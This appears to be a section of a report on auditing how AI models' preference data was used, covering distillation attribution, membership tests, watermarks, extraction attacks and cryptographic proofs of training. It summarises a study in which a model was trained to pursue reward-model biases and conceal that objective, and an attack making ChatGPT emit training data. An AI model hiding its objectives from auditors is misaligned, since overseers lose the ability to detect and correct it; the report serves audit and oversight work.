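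A model's good behaviour doesn't show that its training data is good. Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback's faulty scores, did about as well on two chat tests as the model trained on Argilla's new labels, so those tests alone would have given little reason to suspect the scores.

An auditor learns more by comparing the model from just before preference training with the one from just after, because any difference comes from that stage. Token probabilities from both versions allow a more direct test. The formula behind DPO gives the reward implied by the student's training as $\beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y)$, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The auditor can write a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer and compare their rewards. If the elaborate version scores higher in most of several hundred such pairs, preference training probably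 rewarded elaboration on balance. The formula is exact only if the student's training reached the optimum, and the logarithm is a sum over tokens, so length itself can distort the comparison. An auditor should first try the method on a model with public preference data, such as Olmo.

### Tracing a student's teacher

OpenAI's filing mentions third-party models without naming them, so an outsider may want to work out whose text a model learned from. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) introduced this problem for language models in *Who Taught You That?*. They trained GPT-2 on the outputs of one of five larger models, then tried to tell from GPT-2's answers which model had taught it. Comparing the wording directly was hardly better than guessing. Using sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, they identified the right model 51% to 71% of the time across seven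 datasets, against 20% by chance.

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each student with an earlier version of itself and measured how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers had become. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students they had trained, and from ten candidates for all seven public models in their main test. But it needs token probabilities, a suitable earlier checkpoint and the teacher's full reasoning. When they used only the final answers of DeepSeek's R1, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models.

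A later method, SCOUT, needs only text. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, designed it for models that have had further training since they learned from a teacher:

1. Give the student and every candidate teacher the same prompts.
2. Replace the words in each answer with their parts of speech and count the sequences of three to five.
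3. Average the counts for each candidate into a profile, and drop the patterns that all candidates use at similar rates.
4. Measure how far the student's answers are from each profile, allowing for how far other models' answers usually are.

The resulting score for student $S$ and candidate $T$ is

$$Z(S, T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S, T) - \mu_i(T)\big]$$

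where $\delta_i$ is the distance on prompt $i$, $\mu_i$ the average distance of the other candidates' answers from the same profile, and $\sigma$ the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest score is the likely teacher. If the runner-up is too close, the auditor gives no verdict.

Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that were first trained on R1's answers and then trained further by other groups. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, with both mathematics and conversation prompts. Rawat and colleagues' method also identified R1 for all 12 with mathematics prompts, but for no more than four with conversation prompts. All 12 models descend from the same two R1 students, so the result covers only one teacher.

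False accusations are the main risk. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates for 19 students per kind of prompt, SCOUT never accepted a wrong one. With only 19 students, though, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%. In a similar test by Rawat and colleagues, with the threshold set without the teacher in question, their method falsely named another model for 5 of 19 students. Jang and colleagues also warn that closely related candidates are hard to tell apart and that later fine-tuning can erase a teacher's traces, so finding no teacher doesn't prove that there was none.

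Similar style is even weaker evidence. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), a classifier was run on text from four deployed models with no reported teacher. It attributed most of each model's text to a single model family, about as strongly as it did for student models with known teachers. The developers may have trained on that family's outputs without saying so, or the models may have picked up the style from public web pages and datasets, which contain a lot of text from popular chatbots. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) instead tests whether one model is a fine-tuned copy of another.

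A teacher's owner can get firmer evidence by watermarking its outputs, which means letting a secret key slightly influence the choice of words. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has done this with Claude models released since August 2026. The paper's own detector compares the suspect's answers with text that the teacher wrote under the real key and under many decoy keys. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to match best, so with 999 decoys it would do so by chance once in 1,000 tests.

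Among students that had learned mathematical reasoning, the detector caught 79% under one watermark setting and 45% under another at that false-alarm rate. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3%. Further training on unmarked text can weaken the signal. The test also requires the owner's cooperation because nobody else has the key.

None of these methods was designed to identify a judge. They look for traces of text that a student imitated, but a judge may only choose between two texts that other models wrote. Li and colleagues found much weaker preference leakage from labels than from imitated answers, so tracing a judge this way would probably be harder.

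### Testing whether a pair was in the data

Some outsiders want to know whether a developer used particular pairs, for example the faulty ones in UltraFeedback. A membership test estimates this from the probabilities that the model gives to the text. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built one for preference pairs. It uses the same ratios as DPO:

$$\Delta\rho = \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \rho_\theta(x, y_l)$$

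A pair scores highly if training made the chosen response much more likely and the rejected one less likely. The AUROC was 0.93 for a Mistral model trained with DPO on pairs from Stack Exchange, but 0.52, hardly better than guessing, for a model trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, only the reward model trains on the pairs, so the student is never trained directly to produce or avoid those responses.

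The test also failed on film reviews, where the chosen response was the more positive one. The AUROC was 0.56 with the same Mistral model and DPO. The model quickly learned the general rule, so it treated new pairs much like those it was trained on. Membership tests work best when a model has memorised particular pairs.

The results are worse on a full training pipeline. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model with public data. They matched the texts used in training and the unused texts so closely that a classifier could not separate them by their words. The best test had an average AUROC of 0.68. Across all tests, the average on OLMo 2's preference data was 0.50, the same as guessing, although some sets of mathematics problems were easy to detect.

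The two studies differed in method as well as data. Feng and colleagues compared the student with its own earlier checkpoint or a related model, which most of the tests on OLMo 2 did not do. Their 0.93 is therefore closer to a best case for an auditor with privileged access. Reinforcement learning makes detection harder still. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers can change a model's behaviour without strengthening the usual signs of membership.

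Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 public pairs, of which the developer used 100. A test that flags two thirds of the used pairs and 5% of the others will flag about 67 used pairs and 495 unused ones.

In practice, the auditor won't know that the false-alarm rate is 5%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can establish this rate for a large closed model, because it depends on how the same model would have behaved without the data. Comparing the suspected text with newer text doesn't solve the problem, since the two may differ in topic or style. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their used and unused texts, AUROC rose in some cases and fell in others, by up to 0.42. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery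 Rate Control*, offer a method that works with existing tests and limits the share of accusations that are false, but it presumably also needs suitable unused examples.

Zhang and colleagues accept tests that rely on randomness the data's owner controls. A company that sells preference data could put a random number in a response before delivery. Later, it would compare the probability that a suspect model assigns to this number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 alternatives. If the company accuses a developer only when the real number ranks first, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 1,000. The test can show that a developer used the data, but not whether the labels are right.

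### Recovering training text from a model

An extraction attack tries to make a model produce its training data, so unlike a membership test, it doesn't need a text to check. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that this can work on a closed model, ChatGPT. Their attack disrupted its normal chatbot style and made it emit training data 150 times as often as usual.

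In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to extract data from the later stages of training. Chat models learn special markers that show where a user's message begins. When the researchers gave OLMo 2 only these opening markers, it generated a user's question and an answer. They generated a million of these texts and searched the real fine-tuning data for the closest match in meaning to each. Many were nearly the same as training examples, with changes such as different wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Ordinary text matching would have missed at least nine in ten of these.

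A model fine-tuned on about 930,000 recovered examples scored about as well on most benchmarks as one fine-tuned on the original data, but it scored lower on following precise instructions (50% compared with 66%). A model trained by reinforcement learning also reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

This method has three limits for auditing preference data. Barbero and colleagues recovered fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning questions, not preference pairs, so they have not shown that the method can recover which response a judge preferred. They confirmed the matches by searching the original data, which an outsider can't do with a closed dataset. The method also requires control over the special markers, which companies normally don't give to users of closed models.

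### A blind audit with two levels of access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, provides direct evidence on how much extra access helps. In this experiment at Anthropic, the researchers trained a model to give answers that it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want them, and not to reveal this objective. Its training data included synthetic documents about invented biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate.

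Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams studied the model's internal activity, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data.

This supports giving auditors more than query access, but only one team worked without the extra access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both weights and data, so their results don't show which mattered more. The objective was also easier to find in the data than many real faults would be, because some of the documents openly described the reward models' supposed biases. By contrast, someone reading Olmo's pairs would have found hardly any sign that they increased sycophancy.

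### Relabelling pairs in confidence

An auditor can check the quality of labels only by seeing some of them, but they don't need to leave the developer's control. One way to organise the work would be:

1. The developer fixes the dataset, including its provenance records, and can no longer change it.
2. The auditor draws a random sample, separately for any kind of prompt that needs its own estimate.
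3. People chosen by the auditor relabel those pairs on the developer's premises, or on a computer system that doesn't let them copy anything out. They don't see the stored labels.
4. The auditor runs the other checks on the full dataset in the same place, including tests for duplicates, shortcuts and hidden traits (with SALVE, for example).
5. The developer checks the report for personal or dangerous material, but can't change the figures.

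The auditor could estimate agreement to within about four percentage points from a random sample of 400 pairs, which would expose only 0.4% of a dataset of 100,000. The auditor could also ask for the judge's prompt and show the judge the same pairs in both orders to measure position bias on the real data.

The auditor could also check whether labels described as human came from people. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) sets out how to classify a group of judgements as human or machine-made. Grouping can help because a single judgement reveals little about its source. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that the resulting detector reliably separated the two on several datasets. A choice between two responses contains less information than a set of scores, so an auditor should first test the detector on preference pairs of known origin. If it works, it could help a developer find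 contractors who copied a chatbot's choices.

### Linking the audited data to the model

A developer could show an auditor a clean dataset after training on a worse one. Cryptographic commitments make this harder. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing a single character gives a different code. To build a Merkle tree, the developer hashes every preference pair, then repeatedly joins the codes two at a time and hashes the results until one code, the root, remains. If the developer publishes the root before training, it can later prove that a sampled pair belonged to the original dataset. For 100,000 pairs, each proof needs only 17 other codes. Adding a secret random value to each pair before hashing stops outsiders from confirming guesses about the pair's contents.

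The root proves that nobody has changed the dataset since the developer published the root, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained on that dataset. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that records the documents and model parameters at each training step, but acknowledges that the ledger doesn't independently verify that the training happened as recorded.

Repeating parts of the training would provide that evidence. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to the initial model, the dataset, the training rules, the order of the data and the random seeds. A committee then reruns selected stretches of the training and compares the results with the developer's. If 5% of the stretches were false and rerunning a false one always exposed it, checking 60 random stretches would catch the developer about 95% of the time. Hardware can introduce small differences, so the committee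 has to decide how large a mismatch is suspicious. Preference training is short compared with a model's initial training, so repeating it should take much less computation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a method that keeps the data hidden. The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. The proof shows that every update used permitted data from the committed dataset and followed the agreed rules. The protocol covers training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, so it wouldn't suit a developer who updates the whole model.

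Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested some of these ideas. In their procedures, the developer commits to a random seed in advance. Models briefly fit recent training examples unusually well, so the verifier checks whether a checkpoint shows this effect for data the model has supposedly just seen. If it doesn't, the record is suspect. The procedures caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including every known attack from earlier work on proofs of training.

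An auditor could adapt Zhang and colleagues' use of randomness into a simpler check for preference data. Before training, the auditor adds 20 pairs of meaningless codes to the dataset and tosses a coin to decide which code in each pair to label as chosen. By chance, the finished model would prefer the chosen code in at least 16 of the 20 pairs only about 0.6% of the time. Such a result would therefore show that the developer used the planted pairs, but not that they used the rest of the dataset. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have learned from a few odd examples among 100,000.

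It is harder to prove that the developer used only the approved data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first and on the approved data afterwards. It proposes checking that the initial model is random, but preference training starts from a model that has already been trained. A proof for the preference stage alone would therefore leave the earlier stages unverified. The developer would also have to prove that the audited model is the one it offers to the public.

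Choi and colleagues have shown that parts of such a system work in experiments. Applying it to a leading company's preference data is still a proposal, and the EU's form doesn't call for any commitment. Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the developer used, because the root of a Merkle tree is just as valid for a dataset full of wrong labels.

### How much access to ask for

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. Queries are easy to repeat, test the system as it behaves in practice, and pose less risk to the developer than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than query access.

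Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more than the ability to query a model. Auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. Access to the training data and records also lets them examine how the developer built the model and choose better tests. The argument is especially strong for preference data, because auditors cannot measure how often the labels are right by querying the model, however many queries they make.

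Developers can object that audits are expensive, reveal trade secrets and create security risks. Relabelling a few hundred pairs would take far less staff time than preparing a secure system, agreeing contracts and repeating part of the training. A small company might reasonably offer a sample of pairs without repeating any of the training.

A developer's need for secrecy is a better reason to restrict an audit than to refuse one. An auditor may also work for a competitor, but contractors already read real ChatGPT conversations, so letting a handful of auditors read a few hundred pairs would add little risk of a leak. The full dataset and the judge's prompt are more sensitive because contractors don't normally need to see them.

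Sharing model weights raises the greatest security concern, because someone who stole a copy could run the model. Casper and colleagues recommend technical, physical and legal safeguards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a neutral computer cluster, trusted by both sides, that would run the auditor's chosen checks without revealing the data or weights to the auditor. This suits automated checks better than relabelling, which requires people to read the pairs. An audit of label quality alone does not require the developer to share the weights.

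In this table, each level of access includes the ones to its left. "Model internals" means token probabilities or weights from before and after preference training.

| Audit question | Queries only | Model internals | Preference data, in confidence | Proof linking data to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a particular bad habit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did preference training strengthen it? | Only if both versions accept queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
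| Did the preference pairs cause it? | No | No | Yes, by retraining with altered data | Yes, for the data actually used |
| Whose text did the student imitate? | Likely source, if among the candidates | Stronger evidence | Yes, if provenance records are accurate | Same |
| Did training use a particular pair? | Rarely | Sometimes, after DPO | Yes, if the dataset is genuine | Yes |
| How often are the labels right? | No | No | Yes, within sampling error | Yes, for the data actually used |
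| Did people make the "human" labels? | No | No | Some evidence | Same |
| Is the audited dataset the one used? | No | No | On the developer's word | Yes, in principle |
| Did the developer use any other data? | No | No | On the developer's word | Only for the stages the proof covers |
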